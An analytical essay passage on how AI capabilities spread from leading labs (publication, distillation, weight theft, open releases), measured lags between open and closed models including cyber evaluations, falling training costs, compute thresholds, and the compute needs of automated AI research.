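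## How quickly ideas and capabilities leave the leading laboratory

Audits and insurance can't constrain a group that runs a copied model on its own machines, so how soon such a group can get a copy matters a great deal. Secrecy and limits on access become more worthwhile the longer that takes.

What the follower gets also matters. A follower who learns a training method can use it in every later model but has to supply the chips. Copying a finished model provides its abilities immediately, but may teach the follower little about how to build the next one.

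### Six ways out

Publication is the fastest way for a method to spread. Every developer can read a paper on the day it appears, and then needs only time to test the method and put it into a training run. Some companies publish a great deal. Taboga (2026), in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*, notes that Nvidia releases training data and recipes along with the weights of some of its Nemotron models. The leading laboratories publish much less about their newest methods, so publication mostly spreads what they no longer mind sharing.

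Employees who change firms take knowledge that nobody wrote down, such as which experiments failed and which settings work at large scale. They can start using it within weeks of arriving. Trade-secret law forbids them to take documents, but they still remember what they learned. California, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters, does not enforce most noncompete agreements. However, few people know the whole of a modern training process.

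Followers can rediscover a method without any contact with the leader, and this is easier once they know it can be done. In September 2024 OpenAI previewed o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, and kept the training method secret. About four months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released its own reasoning model, R1, which Taboga judges to have been broadly level with o1 in mathematics and science. This is one of the clearest dated cases of a follower reproducing an unpublished method, but it may not have been fully independent, because OpenAI said at the time that DeepSeek might have trained on the outputs of OpenAI's models.

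Distillation can begin the day a model goes on sale. It copies much of the model's behaviour, but not its weights or the method that produced it. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot AI, of using more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect about 16 million exchanges with Claude. That averages about 670 exchanges per account, which suggests that limiting each customer's use would not stop a determined copier. The Insider's *Белый дом обвинил китайских создателей самой мощной открытой ИИ-модели Kimi K3*, a Russian news report, says that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic began in April to share information about such attempts.

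A thief who copies the weights gets the complete model, perhaps before the developer has released it. Copying may take hours or days, although planning the theft could take far longer. The frequency of such thefts is hard to estimate because victims may not notice them or may prefer to keep quiet.

Anyone can download a model's weights as soon as the developer publishes them, but developers differ in how long they wait to publish. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) compares five releases. OpenAI announced GPT-2 in 2019 and published the largest version 264 days later. Meta's Llama 3.1, DeepSeek R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss came out the day they were announced. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3 in July 2026, eleven days after customers could first use the model.

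Someone who can download a model may not be able to run it. Moonshot recommends at least 64 AI chips for K3, and Moonshot itself was so short of computing capacity that it had to stop accepting new subscribers for a time. Smaller models spread further, and DeepSeek released six of them with R1, each distilled from the large model.

A follower can try several routes at once, which limits what a leader gains by closing any one of them. In Commey's model, each route succeeds at a constant rate, and the rates add up. Suppose a foreign agency would wait four years on average to steal a suitable model, two years to produce one by distillation and one year for some other developer to publish one. The yearly rates are 0.25, 0.5 and 1, which add up to 1.75, so the agency waits about seven months on average. Perfect security against theft would lengthen the wait to only eight months, while preventing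 publication would lengthen it to 16.

These numbers are invented, and the model assumes that the routes are independent. Commey points out that nobody has measured how long a well-resourced adversary needs to get an adequate substitute by any route. Researchers have measured how far followers trail the leader, without separating copying from original research.

### The measured lag

In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models were four months behind the best closed ones on its Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, Epoch took the highest-scoring open-weight model then available and found the latest date on which the leading model had not been significantly better. It then averaged the delays between the two dates.

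This test favours the open models. Because index scores are uncertain, Epoch recalculated them many times from resampled data and counted an open model as having caught up if it beat the older leader in at least 5 per cent of the recalculations. If Epoch had required the open model's score itself to be higher, the lag would have been six months. On average, the scores differed by 8 points, about the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch's previous estimate, covering January 2023 to October 2025, was three months, so its figures do not suggest that open models are catching up.

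Epoch gives two reasons why the true gap may be larger. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, perhaps because their developers tune them more heavily to the public ones. The leading companies also keep some of their best models unreleased, and Epoch can't score those. *How far behind are open models*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, compares public benchmarks with private ones and concludes that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. That correction may be too large, because people who run private tests often reach Chinese models through outside hosting companies, and a badly configured host can make a model look worse than it is.

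Britain's AI Security Institute compared open and closed models only on hacking. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026), it reported that the leading open models performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months before them. It had found a lag of six to ten months in its tests of open models from January to September 2025.

The range of four to seven months comes from two kinds of test. The first was a set of 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or working out what compiled code does. On these, Z.AI's GLM-5.2, released in June, matched Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. The second was a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. On this, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. DeepSeek's V4-Pro was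 five months behind on the short tasks, but on the long attack it did worse than a Claude model that was seven months older and had not been the best at hacking even in its day.

AISI regards the long attacks as weaker evidence because it has only a few of them. Its staff also made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models, which probably lowered those models' scores slightly. The simulated network had no defenders, and none of these results is evidence about biology or AI research.

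All these figures show how long ago the leaders were where the followers are now, which may be quite different from how long the followers will take to reach the present frontier. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) gives an example from an index compiled by the testing company Artificial Analysis. In June the open model GLM-5.2 scored 51, matching a closed model from 3.4 months before. But Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had already reached 60, and the 3.4-month lag can't be used to predict how long an open model would take to gain the other nine points. AISI recorded some of its largest jumps in hacking ability in April, with Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, and warns that its measured lag does not predict whether open models will repeat them.

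### Kimi K3 and long tasks

Moonshot's K3 seemed to have almost closed the gap on the Artificial Analysis index, but it did much worse on hacking. When it appeared in July 2026, it scored 57 on the index, behind only Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The British institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), published the hacking results a week later.

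In the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), K3 reached step 17 of a 32-step attack on average, and the best American models reached step 28.5. K3 finished the attack in one of ten attempts, and the most capable closed models in six or seven. The institutes also asked the models to build a working attack from each of 41 known flaws in the software that runs code inside the Chrome browser. The strongest American models gained full control in 20 cases on average, and K3 in none. K3's overall score on this test, which gives credit for partial progress, was 32 per cent. The leading American models averaged 76.2 per cent, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

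A model can come close to the leaders on short questions and fall far behind on long tasks because mistakes accumulate. If a model has a small chance *ε* of going wrong at each step, and the steps are independent, its chance of going wrong at least once in *T* steps is

1 − (1 − *ε*)<sup>*T*</sup>

A model with a 1 per cent chance of error per step has about a 10 per cent chance of making at least one error over 10 steps and a 63 per cent chance over 100. A test of single steps would barely distinguish this model from a perfect one.

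A model that makes a mistake can still complete its task if it can recover, but Taboga thinks distillation teaches recovery poorly. A copied model learns from the situations its teacher got into, so when it makes a mistake the teacher would not have made, it has no examples to follow. A model trained by reinforcement learning has practised recovering from its own mistakes. Copiers also cannot train on the reasoning that developers hide.

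If this is right, distillation could bring a follower close to the frontier on many benchmarks but leave it well behind on long tasks, including much of AI research. After distillation, however, the follower can do its own reinforcement learning, which would teach it to recover from mistakes but require more compute.

K3's other results also suggest that it doesn't struggle with long tasks in general. Taboga reports that it came second only to Fable 5 on a benchmark of long business projects, in which models produce spreadsheets, presentations and memoranda. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues argue in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (2026) that K3 and Z.AI's GLM 5.3 can do many of the coding and agentic tasks that made Anthropic's revenue grow so fast. So K3's weakness may be specific to hacking, perhaps because Moonshot put less effort into training it for that.

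Whether K3 is a distilled model is disputed. On 22 July Michael Kratsios, the White House's director of science and technology policy, said the government had information that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Fable to develop it. The Straits Times' *White House accuses China’s Moonshot of stealing Anthropic AI* reported that he described an internal platform that let Moonshot switch between ways of reaching American models to avoid detection. He also said that Moonshot had acquired servers with Nvidia's advanced GB300 chips and used others in Thailand, probably for training.

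The public evidence is more limited. According to The Insider, Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, published a statistical analysis showing that K3 calls itself Claude in a significant share of answers. This is consistent with distillation, but a model could also pick up the habit from the many Claude conversations on the open web. In its February accusation, Anthropic attributed 3.4 million of the 16 million exchanges to Moonshot and said they were aimed at coding, tool use and reasoning by AI agents. K3 later did best in these areas. Moonshot has neither confirmed nor denied that such data went into K3.

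In *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*, Shen (2026) reports that researchers objected to the lack of evidence for the White House's claim, and that some pointed to technical innovations in K3. Copying from the public version of Fable could have shaped only the last stages of K3's training, because a model of that size takes months to train and Anthropic published Fable 5's safety documentation on 9 June, about five weeks before Moonshot announced K3. Copying from earlier Claude models could have contributed more.

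The White House's two allegations are also partly competing explanations for Moonshot's progress. If Moonshot trained K3 on large numbers of the best American chips, less of that progress needs to have come from distillation.

### How much of the lead is secret

Followers can only copy what the leader has and they lack, and some of that is simply compute. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, tried to separate the two. They collected 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025, with each model's training compute and its score on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. They then fitted one equation to all of them:

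log-odds of a correct answer = constant + *β* × log(compute) + period effect + developer effect + remainder

The log-odds are the logarithm of the ratio of right to wrong answers, adjusted for guessing. The period effect measures how much all developers' models improved over time for the same compute. The developer effect measures what one company does persistently better than others, which is the "secret sauce" of the title. The remainder is specific to each model.

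In these data, ten times as much compute adds 0.79 to the log-odds. Models from the last third of the period scored 0.69 higher than models from the first third with the same compute, so shared progress had the same effect as using 10<sup>0.69/0.79</sup>, or about 7.5, times as much compute. Differences between developers could be much larger. The most efficient developers needed about one sixtieth of the compute that small developers needed for the same score. But the compute needed for a given score could also differ by a factor of more than 40 between two models from the same company, so much of the efficiency seems to depend on the particular model.

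Compute mattered most at the frontier. The log-odds rose by 2.5 between Meta's Llama 2 70B and OpenAI's GPT-4.5, the top models at the start and end of the period. More compute contributed 2.9, shared progress 0.7 and developers' own methods only 0.3. These add up to more than the total because GPT-4.5 performed worse for its compute than is usual for OpenAI's models. So a competitor that learned every secret method in this period, but could not get the chips, would still have been far from the frontier. Secret and shared methods made much more difference to small models, which is one reason that a given capability gets cheaper.

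This is good evidence about ordinary language models up to early 2025, but weaker evidence about the laboratories that lead in 2026. Mertens and colleagues left out reasoning models such as o1 because they did not know how much compute these use while answering. When they included ten of them, compute was still the largest factor at the frontier, though by a smaller margin. They also had to rely on outside estimates of the compute behind many closed models, but the general pattern held when they dropped those models.

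The estimates are weakest for the companies that matter most here. OpenAI's developer effect corresponds to roughly ten times the efficiency of a small developer, but the margin of error includes no advantage, and the same is true of Anthropic. The method also treats a company's advantage as constant, so it can suggest how much a company keeps to itself but not for how long. Shared progress looks the same in the data whether developers read each other's papers, hired each other's staff or had the same idea independently.

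### How long a follower would need to catch up

Gan describes the race between a leader and a follower with a simple equation. Each month, the follower gains whatever its own research produces, plus a fixed fraction of the gap that separates it from the leader:

follower's monthly progress = *a* + *δG*

Here *a* is the follower's own research, *G* is the gap in capability and *δ* is the fraction of the gap that the leader's ideas close each month. The earlier calculation of where a gap settles used the same rule with invented numbers. Gan's value for *δ* is 10.6 per cent.

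Suppose that the leader stops completely when the gap is 100 units. If the follower did no research of its own and relied on diffusion alone, it would close 10.6 units in the first month but less in each later month, because there would be less left to copy. The gap would be

*G*(*t*) = 100 × e<sup>−0.106*t*</sup>

after *t* months. It would halve in about 6.5 months and halve again in the next 6.5. A quarter would remain after 13 months, and it would never quite reach zero.

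The follower's own research makes it possible to catch up. In Gan's example it contributes about 2.4 units in the first month, or 19 per cent of the follower's progress. If it stayed at that level, the follower would need

*T* = (1/*δ*) × ln(1 + *δG*/*a*) = (1/0.106) × ln(1 + 10.6/2.4) ≈ 16 months

In the full model, the follower's research speeds up because its compute doubles every six months and better AI makes its researchers more productive. This cuts the time to 12 months, twice the follower's initial six-month lag. The follower covers the last part of the distance mainly through its own work.

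A follower's compute therefore matters a great deal in this model. A follower still six months behind but with as much compute as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months, which is partly why export controls appeal to people who want to preserve a lead. Gan then uses the catch-up time to work out how closely two countries would have to monitor each other during a pause.

Gan fitted *a* and *δ* to the AI Futures Project's judgements, so none of this measures diffusion directly. Those judgements put the lead anywhere between four and eight months, and the choice makes a large difference. In a simpler version of the model in which research speeds stay constant, a catch-up time of 12 months implies that diffusion supplies 94 per cent of the follower's initial progress if the lead is four months, but 58 per cent if it is eight.

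The lags that Epoch and AISI measured are close to the assumed lead, but we can't infer *δ* from them. A follower could stay six months behind year after year whether it copied nearly everything or invented nearly everything. We could tell the difference only if the leader stopped, since a follower that relied on copying would then slow down. OpenAI's pauses in August were too short to test this, and other companies kept going. The equation also assumes that ideas flow out smoothly, whereas one theft or open-weight release could close most of the gap in a day.

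### What would settle the question

The most useful evidence would be a list of methods that leading laboratories used but did not publish, showing when the leader first used each one, when each follower had it working, and how the follower got it. No laboratory will publish such a list while the methods are still valuable. But the outside evaluators whom Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to admit could keep a sealed, dated copy and compare it with what followers later publish or reveal to their own auditors. This comparison would still miss followers that do neither.

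Records of when followers match a capability would also help show how it spread. If followers regularly match capabilities while the leader is still keeping its model private, they can't have distilled the model, which leaves rediscovery, theft and departing staff. If they catch up only after the model goes on sale, distillation becomes more likely. Commey suggests recording four dates for each model: when the developer announces it, when customers can use it, when the weights appear and when particular groups of users have it running.

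A leading laboratory could test the argument about distillation without its competitors' help by training two copies of a small model with equal compute, one partly on answers from the laboratory's best model and one without them. It could then compare the copies on short questions and on tasks of increasing length. If the first copy's advantage disappeared on long tasks, Taboga's argument would look much stronger. If the advantage persisted, public benchmark scores would be a better guide to what a distilled model can do.

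If followers mostly rediscover the leading laboratory's methods for themselves, better security and stricter limits on customers would gain little time, and the followers' supply of chips would matter more. If they depend on stealing the leader's weights or training on its models' answers, the leader could slow them down by protecting its own systems.

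## How quickly the cost of a given capability falls

A follower who learns the leader's methods still has to pay for chips, but the cost of any given capability falls every year. Training an image classifier to 93 per cent accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test, cost more than $1,000 in 2017 but only $5 by 2021, according to Heim and Pilz. Language models are also getting cheaper to train, and most estimates of the yearly fall range from about threefold to sixtyfold.

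The cost of training limits who can build a model of a given ability, and the cost of running the model limits what anyone with a copy can do with it. Developers usually charge for running a model by the million tokens (words or parts of words). The cost of finishing a task depends on the price per token, how many tokens the model uses and how often it fails.

### Chips, methods and data

Training gets cheaper when chips, training methods or data improve. Gundlach, in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, breaks down one large fall in cost. OpenAI probably spent between $43,000 and $50,000 on training the largest version of GPT-2 in 2019, and the researcher Andrej Karpathy reproduced it for $672 in 2024. The cost fell roughly 70-fold in five years, or 2.3-fold a year. By 2024 a dollar bought about ten times as many calculations, and Karpathy needed only about a third as many calculations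 as OpenAI because he had better data and did not train on the same text repeatedly. Gundlach attributes the remaining factor of a little over two to software that kept the chips busier. He warns that some of his inputs could be off by a factor of four.

Chips improve fairly slowly. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that a dollar buys about 1.3 times as much computing each year. Most of the disagreement is therefore about algorithmic efficiency, which in practice includes better data. If efficiency triples every year, the compute needed for a fixed capability falls to a third of the previous year's level.

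### Why estimates run from 3 to 60

The most cited estimate is that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance falls by a factor of about 3 each year. It comes from *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), a paper led by Anson Ho of Epoch AI. The estimate covers models from 2012 to 2023, and only pre-training, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. It therefore leaves out the later training that produced reasoning models.

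In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025), Whitfill, Snodin and Becker estimated about 3.5, a figure that includes later training. They started from METR's "time horizon", which is how long a person takes to do the tasks that a model completes half the time. They calculated how fast compute would have had to grow to explain the rise in time horizons by itself, subtracted the actual growth in compute and credited the rest to better methods. However, they estimated the effect of compute from only two model families.

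Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, got about 6. They combined the results of 179 models on 38 benchmarks into one capability score, *C*, and related it to training compute, *F*:

*C* = *k* × log(*F*) + *b*

*k* measures how much ability extra compute buys, and *b* measures the quality of the methods. Among the leading models, *b* rose by 0.297 a year. With an average *k* of 0.168, the compute needed for the same capability fell by a factor of e<sup>0.297/0.168</sup>, or about 6, each year. But that average comes from only three generations of Meta's Llama models, which separately gave yearly factors of 5, 4 and 20. The factor of 20 is so high because extra compute seemed to help Llama 3.1 less, so more of the progress is attributed to better methods.

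The highest estimates come from Aaron Scher of MIRI, in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). Scher took a series of scores on the Artificial Analysis index and tracked the least compute with which any model from 2023 to 2025 had reached each one. That amount fell by a median factor of 16 a year across the scores, and by a weighted average of nearly 60.

The rates for individual scores ranged from about 2× to about 30,000× per year. In the discussion of *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, a critic took this spread as a sign that the method was unreliable. He suspected that two models known for using compute wastefully, Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, had inflated the results. Scher removed both, which left the median at 16× and lowered the average to 44×. The critic withdrew that objection and agreed that 3× was too low, but he still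 thought the method overstated progress, partly because developers increasingly tune their models to benchmarks. Scher expected a rate of 20× for the following year, with an 80 per cent interval from 2× to 200×.

The choice of models matters as much in the data that Mertens and colleagues collected. Among major developers, the compute needed for a modest score on MMLU-Pro fell 50-fold in at most 26 months, or at least sixfold a year. With small developers included, the fall was close to 8,000-fold, or at least 60-fold a year.

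Distillation probably explains some of the difference. *The least understood driver of AI progress*, an Epoch AI essay giving Ho's personal view, describes an early case, DistilBERT, which kept 97 per cent of its teacher model's ability with about 3 per cent of the teacher's training compute. That 3 per cent does not include training the teacher, so only someone who can use a more capable model can make this saving. Scher calls the falling cost of reaching an existing capability "catch-up" progress, and distinguishes it from progress at the frontier, where no better model exists to copy.

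Ho thinks better data may explain much of the progress. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so if efficiency improved tenfold each year, theirs would differ by a factor of about a million. He doubts that new algorithms alone could account for this, since the two models are quite similar in design. Over the same period, developers moved from training on raw web pages to using filtered text and examples written by other models.

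Estimates that hold data and model size fixed are much lower. Programmers compete in a public contest to train a model about the size of the smallest GPT-2 to a set accuracy on eight Nvidia chips. Gundlach calculates from the results gains of only 1.6 times a year, or about 2.2 times with better data. The rate may be higher for large models, since *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) argues that some of the most important innovations save more compute at larger scale.

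Ho's best guess, including all stages of training, is a factor of 10 a year, with an 80 per cent interval from 2 to 50. Ten seems a reasonable working figure for someone worried about the spread of capabilities. The estimate of 3 leaves out later training and most of what followers gain by copying, and the estimate of 60 depends heavily on a few models and on how Scher weighted the scores. But the evidence is too weak to rule out either.

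### The cost of running a model and finishing a task

Prices for running models are public, so they are easier to track. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) found that the median price of a million input tokens fell from about $30 in early 2023 to under $0.50 in early 2026, a fall of roughly fourfold a year. The price of a fixed level of ability fell faster. GPT-4 cost $30 per million tokens in 2023, and by February 2025 Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash did better on most benchmarks for $0.10. That is a 300-fold fall in about two years, or 17-fold a year. The newest and largest models can still be expensive. OpenAI's o1-pro, for example, cost $150 per million tokens.

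A price also includes the seller's profit, so competition can lower it even if the model's running cost stays the same. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, tried to separate these causes. They measured the price of running a model through an entire benchmark, which includes all the tokens it uses. For a fixed score, this price fell between fivefold and tenfold a year. They then looked only at open-weight models, which many companies can offer, and removed the effect of cheaper chips. They attributed the remaining fall, about threefold a year, to algorithmic improvement.

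*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists this result and the threefold estimate for training alongside Amodei's guess of about fourfold. All three imply that the compute needed halves every six to eight months. The agreement could be a coincidence, because a method that reduces the compute needed to run a model may not reduce the compute needed to train one.

While old capabilities get cheaper to use, the best models are getting more expensive. Gundlach and colleagues found that the price of running frontier models through benchmarks rose between threefold and 18-fold a year, because the models were larger and reasoned for longer. If a user can recognise a failed attempt and try again, and each attempt has the same chance of success, the average cost of a finished task is

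price per token × tokens per attempt ÷ chance of success

The price of a token is a poor guide to what an attack or a research project will cost. If the price per token falls tenfold but a new model uses 30 times as many tokens, each attempt costs three times as much. If the chance of success also rises from 10 to 60 per cent, the finished task costs half as much as before. If it rises only to 20 per cent, the task costs 50 per cent more. OpenAI's $1.2 million search of the Linux kernel gives a more useful figure, about $1,270 for each potential flaw it patched.

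### How the leader stays ahead

When training gets cheaper, existing capabilities spread, which Heim and Pilz call the "access effect". The same budget can also buy a better model, which they call the "performance effect".

Suppose a large company can spend $100 million on training a model and a small one can spend $1 million. Today a dangerous capability costs $100 million, so only the large company can reach it. If training costs fall tenfold a year, the small company can afford it in two years. By then, the large company's $100 million buys a model that would have cost $10 billion with today's chips and methods. The large company still has 100 times the small company's budget and may have found a more dangerous capability, but it no longer decides who has the original capability.

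In practice the largest budgets keep growing. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure is rising fourfold a year and was nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Some of this spending goes to serving customers rather than training. But if the large company in the example increased its training budget at that rate and the small one kept its budget flat, the large company's hundredfold advantage would become 1,600-fold in two years.

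The time it takes for a cost of $100 million to fall to $1 million is

*t* = ln(100) / ln(*r*)

where *r* is the yearly rate of improvement. The table gives this time for several rates. It also shows what the same improvement does to a capability that first took 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train.

| Yearly improvement | Years from $100 million to $1 million | Operations needed after two years |
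|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 4.2 | 1.1 × 10<sup>25</sup> |
| 6 times | 2.6 | 2.8 × 10<sup>24</sup> |
| 10 times | 2.0 | 1.0 × 10<sup>24</sup> |
| 16 times | 1.7 | 3.9 × 10<sup>23</sup> |
| 60 times | 1.1 | 2.8 × 10<sup>22</sup> |

### What happens to a fixed compute threshold

Suppose that in January 2026, training a model with a given capability took 10<sup>26</sup> operations, the compute threshold in Illinois' audit law. When the audits start in 2028, a developer could train an equally capable model with about a ninth of that compute if efficiency improves threefold a year, or a hundredth if it improves tenfold. To cover everyone who can train such a model, Illinois would have to lower its threshold by the same factor and keep lowering it.

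A lower threshold means more developers to watch and smaller sites to find. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* points out that if the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, a training run that needs 10,000 chips today will need only about 1,000 in two years. *The Closing Window* (2026) warns that training could eventually move to small clusters that nobody monitors. Some dangerous models may never have needed much compute, such as the specialised models Heim and Pilz mention that predict how a virus's proteins interact with its host.

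A fixed threshold still covers the leading developers, because their training runs keep growing. It therefore suits rules for whoever first reaches new capabilities, including the laboratories most likely to automate their own research, but it can't stop older capabilities from spreading. As budgets grow, it will also cover more models that are no longer unusual. That gives developers a reason to ask for a higher threshold, while controlling older capabilities requires a lower one.

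Falling costs also explain why Plan A tries to hold back algorithms as well as count chips. The plan's supporters estimate that a secret project could have one thirtieth of the compute that the leading laboratories had earlier. If efficiency kept improving threefold a year, such a project could match those laboratories' earlier training runs in about three years, or in about 18 months if efficiency improved tenfold a year.

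### Whether small developers eventually catch up

*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) examines the claim that "meek" models, whose developers never increase their spending, will eventually match frontier models. It assumes that chips improve 1.36-fold a year and algorithms 2.8-fold, that everyone benefits equally, and that the frontier developer also triples its spending each year. The frontier developer's effective compute, which counts better algorithms as if they were extra chips, then grows 11.4-fold a year, compared with 3.8-fold for a developer whose spending stays flat.

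The small developer can catch up only on some measures of performance. If *P* is performance as a function of effective compute, *C*<sub>0</sub> is the compute both start with, and *b* and *a* are the two yearly growth factors, it catches up when

*P*(*b*<sup>*t*</sup>*C*<sub>0</sub>) − *P*(*a*<sup>*t*</sup>*C*<sub>0</sub>)

shrinks to zero as time passes. Fogelson and colleagues prove that this always happens if performance has an upper limit. Nobody can score more than 100 per cent on a test, so once the leader is close to the limit the follower has time to get there too. If performance has no upper limit, the gap usually lasts. It closes only if performance grows more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of compute, which is very slow indeed.

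Their own example shows both outcomes. They start the two developers level at GPT-4, released in March 2023, and let the frontier model's time horizon double every seven months. Their formulas then give these results:

| | Frontier model | Small developer's model |
|---|---|---|
| Success on one-hour tasks, 2028 | 96% | 69% |
| Success on one-hour tasks, 2033 | almost 100% | 97% |
| Time horizon, 2028 | 38 hours | 2.6 hours |
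| Time horizon, 2033 | about 14,000 hours | 67 hours |

On one-hour tasks, the gap in success rate between the frontier model and the small developer's model shrinks from 27 percentage points in 2028 to less than 3 in 2033. But the small developer's model still fails about 100 times as often in 2033, and the gap in time horizon has grown very large. The small developer also falls further behind in time, taking ten years to reach the level that the frontier reached in five and a half. Fogelson and colleagues call these figures stylised and do not offer them as forecasts.

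The right policy depends on whether a danger levels off as models improve. Once a model can reliably guide a novice through the key steps of making a weapon, further improvement may add little to the harm. Small developers will eventually reach that level, and export controls can only delay them. Other dangers keep growing with ability, such as the number of targets an attacker can hit or the speed at which it adapts to defenders. A leading developer that helps defenders against these dangers could preserve an advantage for as long as it outspends everyone else.

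The catch-up argument also depends on leaders sharing their progress. At the combined rate of 3.8-fold a year, the cost of a capability falls from $100 million to $1 million in about three and a half years. If the leaders kept every new method to themselves and small developers discovered none of their own, cheaper chips alone would take 15 years to produce the same fall. Mertens and colleagues found that shared and proprietary methods contributed about equally to the efficiency of small models. If only half of the algorithmic progress, on a logarithmic scale, reached everyone, the fall would take between five and six years. Fogelson and colleagues point out that small developers still catch up in the long run as long as some progress is shared. That is mathematically correct, but governments would have far more time to prepare if catching up took 15 years than if it took three and a half.

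### What would settle the rate

The biggest gap in the evidence is how much compute developers have used to train their models since 2024. Cunningham and colleagues ask companies to publish these figures. Separate figures for pre-training and later training would be more useful, because Ho finds too little public data to measure progress in later training reliably. Developers of distilled models could also report the compute used to train the teacher, which would show how much of the apparent reduction in compute depends on access to a better model.

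A larger version of the GPT-2 contest would measure the cost of catching up more directly. Each year, independent teams could train a model to GPT-4's level as cheaply as possible, with one prize for those who use other models' outputs and another for those who don't. The organisers would have to keep the test questions private so nobody could tune a model to them.

In September 2025, the most efficient model to score 65 on the Artificial Analysis index was DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, which had taken an estimated 3.8 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations to train. Scher's critic predicted that about 3 × 10<sup>23</sup> would be enough a year later, a nearly 13-fold fall, and Scher thought this quite likely. Artificial Analysis has since made its index harder, so checking the forecast would mean running the 2025 tests on models released by September 2026.

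## How much compute self-improvement needs

Falling costs let more developers build what only the leaders could build a year or two earlier. Whether those developers could also use AI to make better AI depends on how much compute the research takes. If useful experiments need nearly as much compute as training a frontier model, rapid self-improvement will stay with a few companies whose data centres are easy to find, and a government that controls chips can slow it. If AI agents can find good ideas and test them on a few hundred chips, someone with a copied model could carry on the work unnoticed.

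In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) argued that once AI has automated AI research, progress could keep accelerating with no additional chips or human researchers. If so, a cap on compute would slow AI progress but not stop it from accelerating.

### The condition for self-sustaining acceleration

Cunningham and colleagues describe a loop. Research makes algorithms more efficient, more efficient algorithms give a more capable model, and the more capable model adds to the research. For progress to keep accelerating, each trip round the loop has to make up for the next improvement being harder to find. That happens when

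return to research × response of research effort to AI capability × response of capability to algorithmic efficiency > 1

Each factor is an elasticity, the percentage by which one thing grows when another grows by 1 per cent.

The return to research is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* explains the usual inference from history, which is that if algorithms have improved faster than research inputs have grown, the returns may be strong enough for an intelligence explosion. Cunningham and colleagues assume that both have tripled each year, which gives a return of 1. At that return, a laboratory that has doubled its algorithms' efficiency needs twice the research effort to keep improving them at the same percentage rate.

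The estimate of how efficiency affects capability uses Epoch's Capabilities Index. Across past models, 1 per cent more training compute goes with about 0.065 more points on the index, and the estimate assumes that 1 per cent better efficiency has the same effect. Gaining one point therefore takes about 15 per cent better efficiency. That gain also makes further research harder, so the laboratory needs about 15 per cent more research effort to keep up its pace. Progress accelerates if a model that is one point better adds more research effort than this. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point above Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have had to make Anthropic's research more than about 15 per cent more productive for progress to accelerate.

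They then estimate what a point has actually been worth. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers any faster. Anthropic's engineers later reported that Claude made them four times as fast. Spread evenly over 16 points, this gives

4<sup>1/16</sup> ≈ 1.09

or 9 per cent a point. To reach the threshold over the same 16 points, the speed-up would have had to be roughly tenfold.

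Several of these inputs are guesses. The fourfold speed-up is the engineers' own estimate, and Cunningham and colleagues think it is very likely too high. It also measures only how fast people do their tasks, which is just part of what research needs. For both reasons, the true figure is probably below 9 per cent. But an average over 16 points hides any recent increase, and Cunningham and colleagues think each point is now worth more than it used to be.

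The return of 1 is no more certain. The tripling of efficiency comes from a study of pre-training that stops in 2023. The tripling of effort leaves out the compute that laboratories use to run AI agents, because outsiders don't know how much they use. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for running coding models internally had grown 100-fold in six months. If efficiency improves tenfold a year, as Ho guesses, while effort triples, the return is ln(10)/ln(3), or about 2.1. The threshold then falls to about 7 per cent a point, which the estimated 9 per cent exceeds.

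So a plausible change to one input reverses the conclusion. In a note for METR, Cunningham and Whitfill call the calibration "very loose" and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

### Enough automated researchers

In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) objects to measuring AI's contribution with a single number, because this implies that enough first-year computer science students could together do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. He therefore separates the share of research tasks that AI can do at all from the amount of work that each unit of compute does on those tasks.

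Self-improvement requires AI to take on more tasks and to need less compute to run, and both have to happen quickly. If AI needs less compute but can't take on new tasks, the remaining human work slows everything down. If it can do more tasks but needs as much compute as before, the laboratory spreads the same chips over more jobs and gains no additional researchers.

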